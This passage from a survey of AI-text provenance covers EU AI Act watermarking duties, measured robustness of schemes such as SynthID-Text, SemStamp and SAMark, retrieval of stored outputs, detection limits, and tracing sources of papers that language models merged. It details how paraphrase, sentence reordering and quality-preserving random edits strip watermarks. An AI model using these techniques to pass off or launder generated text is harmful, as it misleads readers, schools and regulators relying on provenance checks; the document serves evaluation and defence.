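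An earlier test with the same Gemma model used only five texts, and paraphrasing removed the mark from four of them. WaterPark is more informative than either of the smaller tests because its detector worked almost perfectly on unedited text. But its figures may not apply to the detectors that Google and Anthropic run on their own models.

### The law, the Code and the guidelines

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

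The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market, so the duty now covers both new and older systems. Delbianco and colleagues point out that the law exempts systems that assist with standard editing without substantially altering the user's text.

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in final form on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission explains that companies that don't sign must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't conclusively prove it.

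The Commission also published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). They explain how the Commission interprets the law but do not change it. Delbianco and colleagues list some of the cases the guidelines clarify, including source code, standard editing and output that only other machines will read.

The Code requires most content to be marked with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply copied into an email, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text inside a PDF or Word file needs both.

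Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. According to the Code, the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. Delbianco and colleagues found in their simulation that a text just above the threshold may still be too short for a firm result.

The Code lists paraphrasing and "translation cycles" among typical processing operations, alongside word substitution and the insertion or deletion of characters. Marking and detection must still perform as intended after these operations, as far as technically feasible, so a provider's normal testing needs to include paraphrase. Signatories must also assess resistance to deliberate attempts to remove or copy the mark.

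However, the Code sets no minimum detection rate after paraphrase. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against their own internal benchmarks and industry best practice, and the authorities can review the results. If a watermark is detected half as often after moderate paraphrasing, the provider might still comply by showing that nothing better was feasible. The required tests could produce better evidence than the outside studies, since providers have access to their own keys and detectors.

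Detection tools must generally be free, and open to the public if the public may see the content. The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because weak evidence could mislead people. Providers may restrict detectors for these watermarks to verified expert users with a legitimate need, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The restriction must end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

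Each company has its own key, so someone checking an article with no visible mark may have to query several detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier through a shared detection service, a standard way of routing queries, a public marker in the content that points to the right detector, or a comparable solution.

### Which companies mark text

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, xAI and the large Chinese AI companies are not on the list, but Article 50(2) still applies to them if they provide generative systems on the EU market.

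Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice does not show that a company has started marking text. The evidence of marking is clearest for Google and Anthropic. Google had put SynthID-Text into Gemini by 2024, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented SynthID as part of the company's work on transparency.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For most of them, this includes text generated through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. The marking applies worldwide. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible organisations and selected businesses, so an ordinary reader of the council article could not use it.

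OpenAI's position on text is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. That was before the December deadline for older systems, so OpenAI's practice may have changed since.

### What a detector result means

A positive result is evidence that a particular provider's model chose many of the words, but it does not establish where the ideas or facts came from. If a reporter writes the council article in Spanish and Claude translates it, the English version carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and that the mark does not identify the user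 or conversation.

A positive result also doesn't show that the text is unchanged since the model wrote it. Someone could edit an article to turn a 2 percent fare rise into 20 percent, which would damage the mark at only a few positions. The article would probably still test positive, even though the model never produced the false figure.

Some positive results have other causes. Unmarked text can score above the threshold by chance, and a forger who has learned enough about a watermark can imitate it. A model that another company trained on marked output may also reproduce traces of the mark, as *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* points out.

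A negative result is evidence only about the watermark the detector looks for, so Claude's detector would miss text from Gemini. It could also miss text from Claude if the passage was short or highly factual, or if someone had paraphrased or translated it. Anthropic expects some of the mark to survive light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. The independent tests suggest that a much less extensive rewrite is often enough to remove it.

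The table uses the WaterPark rates to show how paraphrase changes the value of each test result as evidence. It assumes that, before the test, the article was equally likely to have come from the marked model or to be unmarked text, and that the false positive rate stays at 1 percent after editing.

| Editing | Marked texts detected | Chance that the model wrote it after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
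|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 49.8% | 98% | 34% |
| One paraphrase by ChatGPT | below 30% | below 97% | above 41% |

Under these assumptions, a positive result remains strong evidence after moderate paraphrasing, but a negative result no longer rules the model out. The strength of a positive result also depends on how common marked text is. If only one article in 20 came from the marked model, an article that tested positive after moderate paraphrasing would have a 72 percent chance of being from that model. If the false positive rate rose to 5.4 percent, the open-source detector's rate on paraphrased human texts, the chance would fall to about 33 percent, too low for a university to responsibly accuse a student on that basis alone.

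## Watermarks based on meaning, stored outputs and the limits of any watermark

A paraphrase should preserve a text's meaning, so two other methods use meaning to recognise a model's output. A provider can tie the watermark to the meaning of whole sentences, or it can store everything its model writes and search the stored texts for a match in meaning. Mathematical results also show limits on what any detector can achieve once someone edits the text freely.

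### Marking sentences instead of tokens

*SemStamp* (2023) applies the idea of the green list to sentences. Random planes cut the embedding space into regions, and the secret key determines which regions are allowed. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, tested it with eight regions, of which two were allowed at each step. The software writes each sentence as follows:

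1. It finds the region of the previous sentence and combines it with the key to choose the allowed regions.
2. The model drafts a sentence, and an encoder, the network that computes embeddings, finds the draft's region.
3. If the region is allowed and the draft is not too close to its edge, the software keeps the sentence. Otherwise the model drafts another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The detector splits a text into sentences, works out the allowed regions at each step and counts the sentences that fall in them. An unmarked sentence should fall in an allowed region a quarter of the time. Among 12 scored sentences, that gives an average of three by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a text in which all 12 qualify has a z-score of 6. Diaa and colleagues needed a threshold of 2.84 for a 1% false positive rate. The text therefore still tests positive if four of its 12 sentences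 fall outside the allowed regions (z = 3.3), but not if five do (z = 2.7).

Swapping synonyms usually moves a sentence's embedding only a little, so the sentence tends to stay in its region. *SemStamp* also describes training the encoder further so that paraphrases get similar embeddings. A random plane can still separate two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the planes with clusters of similar sentences from a given type of text, so that the borders are less likely to separate close paraphrases.

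Embeddings barely change when a sentence gains or loses a "not", so if an editor deletes the "not" from the sentence about the night route, the sentence probably stays in the same region and the article still tests positive.

### Moving, splitting and merging sentences

Suppose the article contains the sentences "The council raised bus fares by 2 percent" and "It rejected the new night route". An editor who joins them with "but" changes almost no words. The detector now computes one embedding for the joined sentence, which may fall in a different region from either original. The joined sentence also determines the allowed regions for the next sentence, so a merge can spoil two tests. It also leaves the detector with one fewer sentence to count. Splitting a sentence can spoil three tests, those for the two halves and the following sentence.

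Reordering sentences weakens the watermark even if their wording doesn't change. The detector tests a moved sentence against the regions determined by its new neighbour. Unless the old and new neighbours lie in the same region, the moved sentence has only a one-in-four chance of counting as watermarked. Reordering is less of a problem for token watermarks because an editor can rarely shuffle neighbouring words without changing the meaning.

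Diaa and colleagues measured how much these changes matter. They counted a removal as successful if the rewritten text fell below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate and, according to a language model, kept at least 90 percent of the content. Programs that paraphrase one sentence at a time succeeded on at most 11.9 percent of SemStamp texts and 5.2 percent of k-SemStamp texts. DIPPER, which can rearrange a whole passage, succeeded on 39.7 percent and 30.3 percent, respectively.

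The contrast was greatest for PMark, a 2026 watermark that uses the key to choose the allowed side of each dividing plane separately for every position in the text. Sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing removed it from 2.8 percent of texts, while DIPPER removed it from 26.9 percent. Early tests that kept the sentences in order therefore greatly overstated how well watermarks of this kind survive ordinary rewriting.

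### SAMark's answer to reordering

*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on sentence order by using the same allowed region for every sentence of a response. Its watermark, SAMark, has two secret directions in embedding space. A sentence lies on the positive or negative side of each, which gives four combinations. The software picks one combination at random for each response, drafts 64 candidates for every sentence, and considers only those with that combination.

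It then favours candidates far from the dividing line, because a paraphrase is less likely to push them across. The score for each direction is the hyperbolic tangent of 30 times the cosine between the sentence and that direction, with the sign set so the chosen side is positive. A cosine of 0.01 scores 0.29 and one of 0.05 scores 0.91. In one comparison, using this score during writing raised the detection rate after a thorough rewrite from 67.4 to 93.2 percent.

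The detector has the two directions but no record of which sides the software chose. For each direction, it adds up the cosines of all the sentences and takes the side with the larger total. It then measures how consistently the sentences lie on that side. Reordering the sentences does not change these sums. Merging two sentences should also do less harm than under SemStamp, since both come from the same side and the merged sentence probably stays there.

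Huo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite whole documents in two ways, with a plain paraphrase and with a more thorough one that changed the wording throughout. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for texts from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The prompts came from BookSum, a dataset for summarising books, and C4, a collection of web pages.

| Watermark | BookSum, unedited | BookSum, plain rewrite | BookSum, thorough rewrite | C4, unedited | C4, plain rewrite | C4, thorough rewrite |
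|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 100.0% | 77.7% | 29.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 99.2% | 44.1% | 25.1% |
| SemStamp | 96.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 95.1% | 28.6% | 17.2% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.6% | 61.7% | 43.1% | 92.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| PMark | 98.0% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 96.2% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| SAMark | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 76.8% |

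Tying a watermark to meaning was not enough to make it robust. After a plain rewrite, the detector caught more green-list texts than SemStamp texts in both datasets. SAMark led the green list by less than one percentage point on plainly rewritten C4 texts. Its advantage was clearest after thorough rewriting, which reduced its detection rate barely more than plain rewriting did. On a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, its detection rates after thorough rewriting were 90.2 percent for BookSum and 72.9 percent for C4. After translation into another language and back, between 82.3 and 88.2 percent of SAMark texts remained detectable across both models and datasets.

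Diaa and colleagues got much worse results from SAMark. On unedited texts from Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 45.7% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate and 86.2% at a 5% rate. They attribute this to the detector inferring the chosen sides from the text itself. An unwatermarked article that sticks to one topic may have most of its sentences on one side, and will then score highly. To keep false positives on human-written news at 1%, they had to set the threshold at 13.5, compared with 7.0 for 5%.

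The two teams used different models, and Diaa and colleagues had a competing design to promote. But their explanation follows from how the detector works, and it applies to text like a news story about one council meeting. A provider would need to measure SAMark's false positives on single-topic human writing before relying on the higher figures.

### What the extra robustness costs

SAMark's software generates about 47 tokens for every token it keeps, so a 600-token article would take about 28,000. In the tests it needed 0.22 seconds per output token, compared with 0.04 for the green list, and the true gap may be larger because the sentence-level methods ran on different serving software. SAMark's detection takes little compute because it needs only the encoder, while PMark's detector needs the language model to generate over 1,000 tokens for each sentence it checks.

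Huo and colleagues also report about 65 generated tokens per output token for SemStamp, which would mean that SAMark uses less compute. But SAMark always generates the full 64 drafts per sentence, while Diaa and colleagues found that SemStamp needed only 8.8 on average when it stopped at the first acceptable one.

The evidence is too mixed to establish that SAMark leaves writing quality unharmed. GPT-4.1-mini compared each SAMark text with an unmarked one and preferred SAMark in 82 percent of cases for C4 texts from Mistral, but in only 34.2 percent for BookSum texts from Nemotron, where it preferred the unmarked text in 46 percent. When the same judge ranked the output of all the methods together, SAMark ranked below unmarked text in three of four settings, including the one where it won 82 percent of direct comparisons.

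Restricting every sentence to one region also encourages repetition, so SAMark rejects drafts that resemble earlier sentences and rewards new vocabulary. These measures reduced the share of repeated four-token sequences from 29 percent to 5 percent.

Diaa and colleagues propose k-SwordStamp, which also uses one allowed set of regions throughout. The key fixes that set in advance, so detection doesn't require guessing it. The software keeps the candidate sentence that lies deepest inside an allowed region. It also splits long sentences where the embedding changes most, rather than treating each sentence as a unit. If an editor merges two sentences, the detector can often find the old boundary.

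They tested it with an attack designed for sentence-level watermarks, which rewrites the whole text to move its embeddings as far as possible, without access to the key or detector. With the detector set to a 5 percent false positive rate, the attack removed the watermark while keeping at least 90 percent of the content in 10.8 percent of texts for k-SwordStamp, 32.6 percent for SAMark and 47.9 percent for SemStamp. These rates include texts that the detector would have missed without the attack (13.8 percent for SAMark).

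k-SwordStamp caught 93.6 percent of unedited texts at a 1% false positive rate. However, it needed about 107 drafts per sentence, compared with 4.9 for k-SemStamp, and a model's score for writing quality fell from 80.6 to 76.2 percent. The tests covered only English news of up to 256 tokens from one model.

### A contest with unknown rewriting

PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, held a contest in 2026 that tested watermarks against attacks their designers did not know in advance. Designers who test their own watermarks know which attacks to expect. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) announced the rules. Each team submitted one program that adds a watermark to an existing text and another that detects it. The organisers ran the first program, altered the marked texts automatically in undisclosed ways, and then ran the second. A sandbox prevented the programs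 from passing information between the two steps.

PAN's *Text Watermarking* lists results on political speeches for seven systems and a baseline that uses the green list. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of unmarked texts correctly identified as unmarked, so guessing would give 0.5. The best system scored 0.824 and the baseline scored 0.720.

An accuracy of 0.824 could mean that the winning detector wrongly flagged 17.6 percent of unmarked texts and missed the same share of marked ones. It could also mean that the detector wrongly flagged only 1 percent of unmarked texts but caught just 65.8 percent of marked ones. The leaderboard gives neither rate. It also combines alterations of varying severity, so accuracy on paraphrased texts alone may have been higher or lower than 0.824.

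The final ranking multiplied balanced accuracy by the similarity between the marked speech and the original. Similarity mattered because software that marks a finished text has to change some of its words. The winner changed very little, with a BLEU score of 0.948. (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and is 1 for identical texts.) Another system had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.819, but reworded nearly everything, with a BLEU score of 0.071. So replacing far more of the speaker's words did not make the mark noticeably more durable.

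### Searching stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues, who built DIPPER, proposed the other approach, which needs no watermark. The provider keeps every text its model generates. To check an article, it searches for the closest stored text and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" compares two ways to search stored outputs. One measures the cosine between embeddings, and the other uses BM25 to find the closest stored text and then scores the share of words in common. The test used 3,000 stored answers from GPT2-XL, each about 300 tokens long. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 identified 97.8% of the strongest DIPPER paraphrases, the embedding search 87.7%, and the green-list detector 55.8%.

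Matching words probably worked better than matching meaning because the names, numbers and technical terms that paraphrasers tend to keep are often rare, and BM25 favours rare words. In the council article, these would include the mayor's name and the bus route number. Such words carry little of a watermark, so search works best on some of the text that a watermark cannot use.

A larger database contains more texts that happen to resemble a human-written article, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1 percent. Krishna and colleagues tested this with another model's outputs. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3 to 97.3 percent for texts in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0 to 80.4 percent for those in the style of Wikipedia. Encyclopedia articles probably resemble one another more than passages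 from novels do.

A popular chatbot may answer millions of queries a day, so 15 million texts could be only a few days' output. The Wikipedia results suggest that searching years of conversations would miss many more paraphrases, at least for factual writing. Short passages are also hard to match. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to search for, though its performance levelled off from about 50 tokens.

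Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, and that one search at that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop. A large company could easily afford the storage. Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because the database would contain every answer the chatbot gave, including answers about users' health or legal troubles. Even a service that returns only "match" or "no match" can reveal private information. For example, an employer who suspects that a worker asked a chatbot for help with a complaint could submit a likely version of it and check for a match. A provider could protect users by deleting old conversations, but it could then no longer recognise text from those conversations.

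The search cannot cover models that people run on their own computers, because the developer never receives the output. A watermark might still work there if the developer trains it into the weights. Like a detected watermark, a match does not prove that the chatbot wrote the text, because the database also contains articles that users wrote themselves and the chatbot only corrected.

Unlike any watermark, stored text lets the provider look at the original. If someone changed the fare rise from 2 to 20 percent, comparing the altered text with the stored version would show the change.

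### A ceiling on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues, whose repeated paraphrases removed most of the green-list signal, also derived a limit on how well any detector can separate machine text from human text. Delbianco and colleagues give it as:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between machine text and human text. It is the largest gap that any possible rule for flagging texts could achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

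The formula follows from this definition. A detector with a false positive rate of x can have a true positive rate of at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. The AUC is the average true positive rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so it can be at most the average of this maximum, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

If TV is 0.2, the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector can catch more than 21% of the machine texts. As models write more like people, TV shrinks and the maximum AUC approaches 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing.

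This is a serious problem for detectors that look for a machine-like style. It matters less for a watermark, which adds a difference that can be detected with the key. Even a watermark that leaves each word's probability unchanged on average over all keys, such as SynthID-Text, makes the marked text differ from unmarked text under the key in use. SAMark detected 88.1% of marked texts after thorough rewriting, at a 1% false positive rate, which implies a distance of at least 0.87 for those texts. The limit starts to matter when editing has removed most of the difference.

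Krishna and colleagues object that the result does not apply to their search, because a database match doesn't depend on how human the text sounds. The inequality still holds, but once the database is fixed, the relevant machine texts are the stored ones and their paraphrases. These are very different from human articles on other subjects, so the distance is large and the ceiling is high.

They also cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) as showing that the impossibility proof fails in practical settings. Testing many texts from the same source can get past the limit for a single text. Suppose the best rule flags 60 percent of machine texts and 40 percent of human ones, so TV is 0.2. An account posts 100 independent reviews, all written by a person or all by a machine. If investigators accuse the account when the rule flags at least 52 reviews, they catch about 96 percent of machine accounts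 and wrongly accuse about 1 percent of human ones. This could help a website find automated accounts, but not a university that has only one essay to test.

### Wandering until the watermark is gone

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a limit that applies directly to watermarks. As Diaa and colleagues summarise it, the attacker needs one tool to check whether a changed text is still good enough and another to propose small changes with a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The proof also assumes that a series of such changes can reach the whole range of good texts fairly quickly, without getting stuck among close variants of the original.

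The attacker starts with the marked article and makes one small random change. If the judge rates the result good enough, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it. After many repetitions, the article barely depends on the original and is close to a random draw from all the good articles that such changes could reach.

Neither tool uses the key, so this final version is unrelated to it. A detector with a low false positive rate rarely flags text unrelated to its key, so it will rarely flag this version. The attacker has removed the mark without knowing the key, querying the detector or knowing which watermark the provider uses.

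How far this applies to paraphrase depends on what the judge requires. If any good article about the council will do, the process may end with an article that has different quotations and a different emphasis, which is not a paraphrase. If every sentence must keep the same facts, far fewer texts qualify, and a watermark tied to meaning might survive in all of them. But a watermark that survives every possible paraphrase would also flag an article with the same content that a person wrote independently. Such false positives could easily occur with short factual notices.

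The theorem rules out a general guarantee against an attacker with both tools, but Delbianco and colleagues stress that it does not make every deployed watermark useless. In practice, a reliable judge may be expensive, and the process may take many steps. An attacker with a model as good as the provider's can skip this process and have their own model write the article.

An experiment by Diaa and colleagues gives some idea of the difficulty. Their attacker had the key and detector for k-SwordStamp, which Zhang's attacker doesn't need, but had no judge of quality. With the most extensive search, 85.4 percent of the rewritten texts escaped detection at a 5 percent false positive rate. Only 46.5 percent of those kept at least 90 percent of the content, so the attack succeeded on 39.7 percent of texts. A good judge would presumably have raised that figure by rejecting bad rewrites during the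 search.

### Guarantees for limited editing

A watermark can be provably robust if the proof assumes a limit on how much the editor changes. Unigram, a variant of the green-list watermark, uses one fixed list for the entire text, so changing a token affects only whether that token counts as green. The number of edits needed to remove the mark therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, provided the model had enough freedom in its choice of words.

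In a 200-token text with 160 green tokens, where chance would give 100, even an editor who knows the list has to replace 32 green tokens, or 16 percent of the text, with red ones to bring the z-score below 4. In a 2,000-token text with 1,600 green tokens, the editor has to replace 511, or about 26 percent. These are minimums for word replacement, and a full paraphrase can easily exceed them, so it can remove the watermark without contradicting the guarantee.

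*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a watermark that carries a message, such as the user, the time or the model version. The software normally picks each token with a random number between 0 and 1. PURA derives this number from the key and shifts it by an amount that encodes part of the message, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The detector estimates from each token where the shifted number lay and combines these estimates across the text. With a 36-bit message (one of about 69 billion possible) in 200 tokens, it recovered the whole message 91.7 percent of the time.

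Guo and colleagues prove that the probability of misreading any one bit falls exponentially with the length of the text, as long as the attack's strength stays below a limit. This is compatible with Zhang's theorem because that theorem allows the attacker to keep editing indefinitely. The proof requires enough of the evidence in the tokens to stay aligned with the key, and a full paraphrase may leave too little.

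## Finding the sources of papers plagiarised by language models

Plagiarism software searches published work much as a provider searches its stored outputs. Language models have made plagiarism harder to trace because they can easily paraphrase a whole paper or merge several papers into one.

### From word sequences to retrieval and alignment

A simple plagiarism detector looks for sequences of words that two texts share. The invented sentence about bus fares has 21 words, which make 19 overlapping three-word sequences. The version with synonym swaps keeps nine of these, and the fully reworded version keeps none, although it still shares "on Tuesday" and "2 percent" with the original. A detector could look for two-word sequences instead, but it would match many unrelated articles.

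Comparing every passage of a suspicious paper with every passage in a large collection would take too long. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Representational Similarity* that the software therefore usually retrieves possible sources first, then aligns their passages with those in the paper. Paraphrase can make either step fail. If retrieval misses the source, the software never compares the two texts.

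Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, measured how paraphrase by language models affects word matching by rerunning a matcher from PAN's 2012 contest. On test data from 2012, it found 35 percent of the copied text, and 99 percent of what it flagged was copied. On scientific papers with paragraphs that language models had paraphrased from other papers, it found 8 percent, and only 59 percent of what it flagged was copied.

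Commercial software had similar trouble with earlier models. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) tested PlagScan, one of the best products in an earlier European comparison. It did no better than guessing on paragraphs that GPT-3 had paraphrased. People asked whether a machine had paraphrased a paragraph were right 53 percent of the time. The best language model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of up to 66 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. But neither the people nor the language models saw the originals, so their results show how hard it is to recognise a paraphrase by its style, not to find its source.

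### Merged papers in the 2026 contest

PAN's 2026 contest tested source retrieval. Greiner-Petter and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who produces a plausible scientific paper with minimal effort while trying to avoid detection. They chose groups of papers on related topics from arXiv, an open archive of scientific papers, and had four language models merge two, three or four of them into a new paper. The models were GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 27B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model.

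Each model first merged two papers, then merged the result with the next, and so on. The last paper added therefore had the most direct influence on the final text. For each of 200 merged papers, the contestants' software had to rank the likely sources among 100,000 articles. (Guo and colleagues count 86,822 in the dataset.)

The main measure, nDCG@10, is based on the true sources in the first ten results. Each one earns points, with more for higher positions and for sources added later, and the total is divided by the highest possible total. In a paper merged from three sources, the last source added is worth 3 points and the other two are worth 1 point each. Each source's points are divided by log₂(position + 1), so a perfect ranking earns 3 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 4.13 points. A search that ranks the last source first and misses the other two earns 3 points, for an nDCG@10 of 3 / 4.13 = 0.73.

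A system can therefore have a high nDCG@10 and still miss most of the sources. The table also gives recall for the first 10 and first 100 results. JLP, FosuAI and ENGsTF are contest teams, and the other rows are the organisers' baselines.

| Search method | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLP: BM25 and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 0.799 | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| ENGsTF: BM25 and embeddings, then a second model to reorder the results | 0.642 | 67.1% | 84.0% |
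| FosuAI: BM25, one paragraph at a time | 0.626 | 63.0% | only ten results submitted |
| BM25 | 0.553 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| LinQ embeddings | 0.391 | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers | 0.184 | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The organisers included number matching because models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase. It did poorly, perhaps because a merged paper leaves out most of the numbers in its sources and because many unrelated papers share common numbers.

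### Why word search beat meaning search

Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the strength of BM25 to the specialised terms in scientific papers, which often survive heavy paraphrasing. A model can easily reword "we find that", but it has few alternatives for the name of a particle or an algorithm. BM25 gives more weight to rare words like these, as it did in Krishna and colleagues' search of stored chatbot answers, and a full paper contains many of them. An embedding of a whole paper, by contrast, probably reflects mainly its topic, which many other papers in the collection share.

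But embeddings do much better when they are used to compare smaller pieces of text. Guo and colleagues got an nDCG@10 of 0.743 on the same contest data by using LinQ to compare individual sentences of the merged paper with short passages from the candidates. In their tests, BM25 scored about 0.50 whether they searched with the whole paper or with a few sentences at a time. The organisers' embedding baseline compared pieces of text that were too large, so the contest does not show that meaning is a worse clue than wording.

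The winning team's software searched for each sentence separately, using both BM25 and embeddings, then combined the scores for each candidate paper. JLP also tried longer queries, from several sentences up to the whole document, but single sentences worked best.

The likely reason is that a longer query mixes material from several sources. Suppose a council article combines one report about bus fares with another about the night route. A search with a single sentence should lead to the report it came from, but a search with the whole article would favour whichever report contributed more of the article's distinctive words.

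The contest results fit this explanation. For papers with three sources, most teams often found the last source but neither of the first two. JLP's results did not show this pattern. But JLP also created 200 practice cases to tune its settings, so sentence-level search may not explain its entire lead.

### How the choice of test papers affected the results

JLP's software found 96 percent of the sources in its first 100 results, but the organisers had chosen papers whose sources were still recoverable. The models produced 898 usable papers from 1,000 attempts. The organisers filtered these by length, then had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the rest on criteria that included concrete clues to the sources, visible traces of at least two sources, and clues spread across several sections. GPT-5.4 then used these scores to choose the final 200.

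Gemini gave the selected papers an average of 8.0 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.9. The selection also penalised papers that were too easy to trace, so it did not entirely favour the search software, but it removed many of the papers that a plagiarist could have used most safely. Among the 200 remaining papers, there was only one that no system could trace. It discusses digital health tools, while its supposed sources are about video production and image-recognition models.

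Every suspicious paper in the contest had at least two sources in the collection. Real plagiarism screening also has to handle papers that aren't plagiarised and collections that lack some of the sources. Bevendorff and colleagues originally planned to include authentic papers, for which the software should report no source, and publications from medicine and the humanities. The final test used only papers generated from arXiv articles, two-thirds of them with sources in physics. BM25 may do worse in fields with less specialised vocabulary.

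Greiner-Petter and colleagues also created a less controlled set by giving GPT-OSS three papers and asking it to write one new paper from them. They removed faulty outputs but did not check the remaining 543 papers for recoverable traces. The organisers could not test the winning system on this set because JLP had not submitted its code. They later corrected the results because the original set contained invalid papers.

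In the corrected results, BM25 scored 0.477, the LinQ baseline 0.450 and the best contest system 0.729. FosuAI's paragraph search improved from 0.626 on the main set to 0.699. But the first true source tended to appear lower in the rankings. For BM25, the average of 1 divided by that source's position fell from 0.832 to 0.570. The share of papers on which every system scored low also rose.

The two sets are hard to compare because the one-shot papers all came from GPT-OSS, whose papers were among the easier to trace in the main set. The scoring also gave the one-shot papers' three sources equal weight.

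A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many of the supposed sources the model used. It could ignore one of the three papers or invent much of the content. The organisers question whether some of the generated texts still contain enough traceable material to count as plagiarism, so they did not use them for the main ranking. Failing to return a source lowers a system's recall even if nothing from that source remains in the text, so recall on this set may understate how well the systems find material that the model did reuse.

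### False accusations

A search always ranks some paper first, even if the suspicious text is original. Before accusing anyone, an investigator also needs to know how often the software wrongly identifies a similar paper as the source.

PAN's 2025 contest covered only alignment. LinQ did best overall, finding about 80 percent of the copied material, but only about half of what it flagged was copied. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also found that a baseline using Llama embeddings flagged a model's innocent rewordings about twice as often as plagiarised paragraphs.

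Guo and colleagues used data from that contest to test how well software detects copying between two papers. Of the 6,791 pairs in the test, 70 percent involved copying. BM25 and LinQ each recognised 95 percent of the copied pairs, but BM25 also flagged 76 percent of the other pairs and LinQ flagged 66 percent. The researchers had set the thresholds to get the best F1 score on data with mostly plagiarised pairs. A university that screens mostly honest essays would need much stricter thresholds, and would then miss more copying.

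Guo and colleagues' own method measures how much a possible source helps a language model predict the suspicious text. For each token, the software calculates

gain = ln(probability with the source in the model's input / probability without it)

If "fares" has a probability of 0.05 without the source and 0.5 with it, the gain in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. A source about "ticket prices" can also make "fares" more likely, so the two texts don't need to share wording. Using Llama 3.1 8B and averaging the gains over the whole text, the method recognised 97 percent of the copied pairs but also flagged 20 percent of the other pairs.

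The researchers then used the gain to reorder the top 1,000 candidates for each paper in the 2026 contest, averaging only the largest 2 percent of the token gains. This raised nDCG@10 from 0.768 to 0.832, above JLP's score. However, they chose the settings using 160 of the 200 papers and calculated the 0.832 on all 200, so it may be slightly too high. The method also takes a lot of compute because the language model has to process the suspicious paper again with every candidate.

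Two newspapers that independently report on the same council meeting will share names, figures and events. Guo and colleagues tested whether detection methods mistake such overlap for copying, using 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same topic or event. BM25 flagged 71 percent of the pairs as copied, and the average gain flagged 63 percent. A classifier that used the distribution of gains across the text flagged only two pairs. Some of the pairs may involve real copying, since nobody had checked how the journalists wrote the articles. The test also doesn't measure how many real copies the classifier would catch.

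### Copied methods in AI-written research proposals

Language models can also reproduce someone else's method without a user asking them to plagiarise. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a published procedure for producing new research ideas. The other 14 were proposals and papers that earlier studies had presented as examples of AI-generated research.

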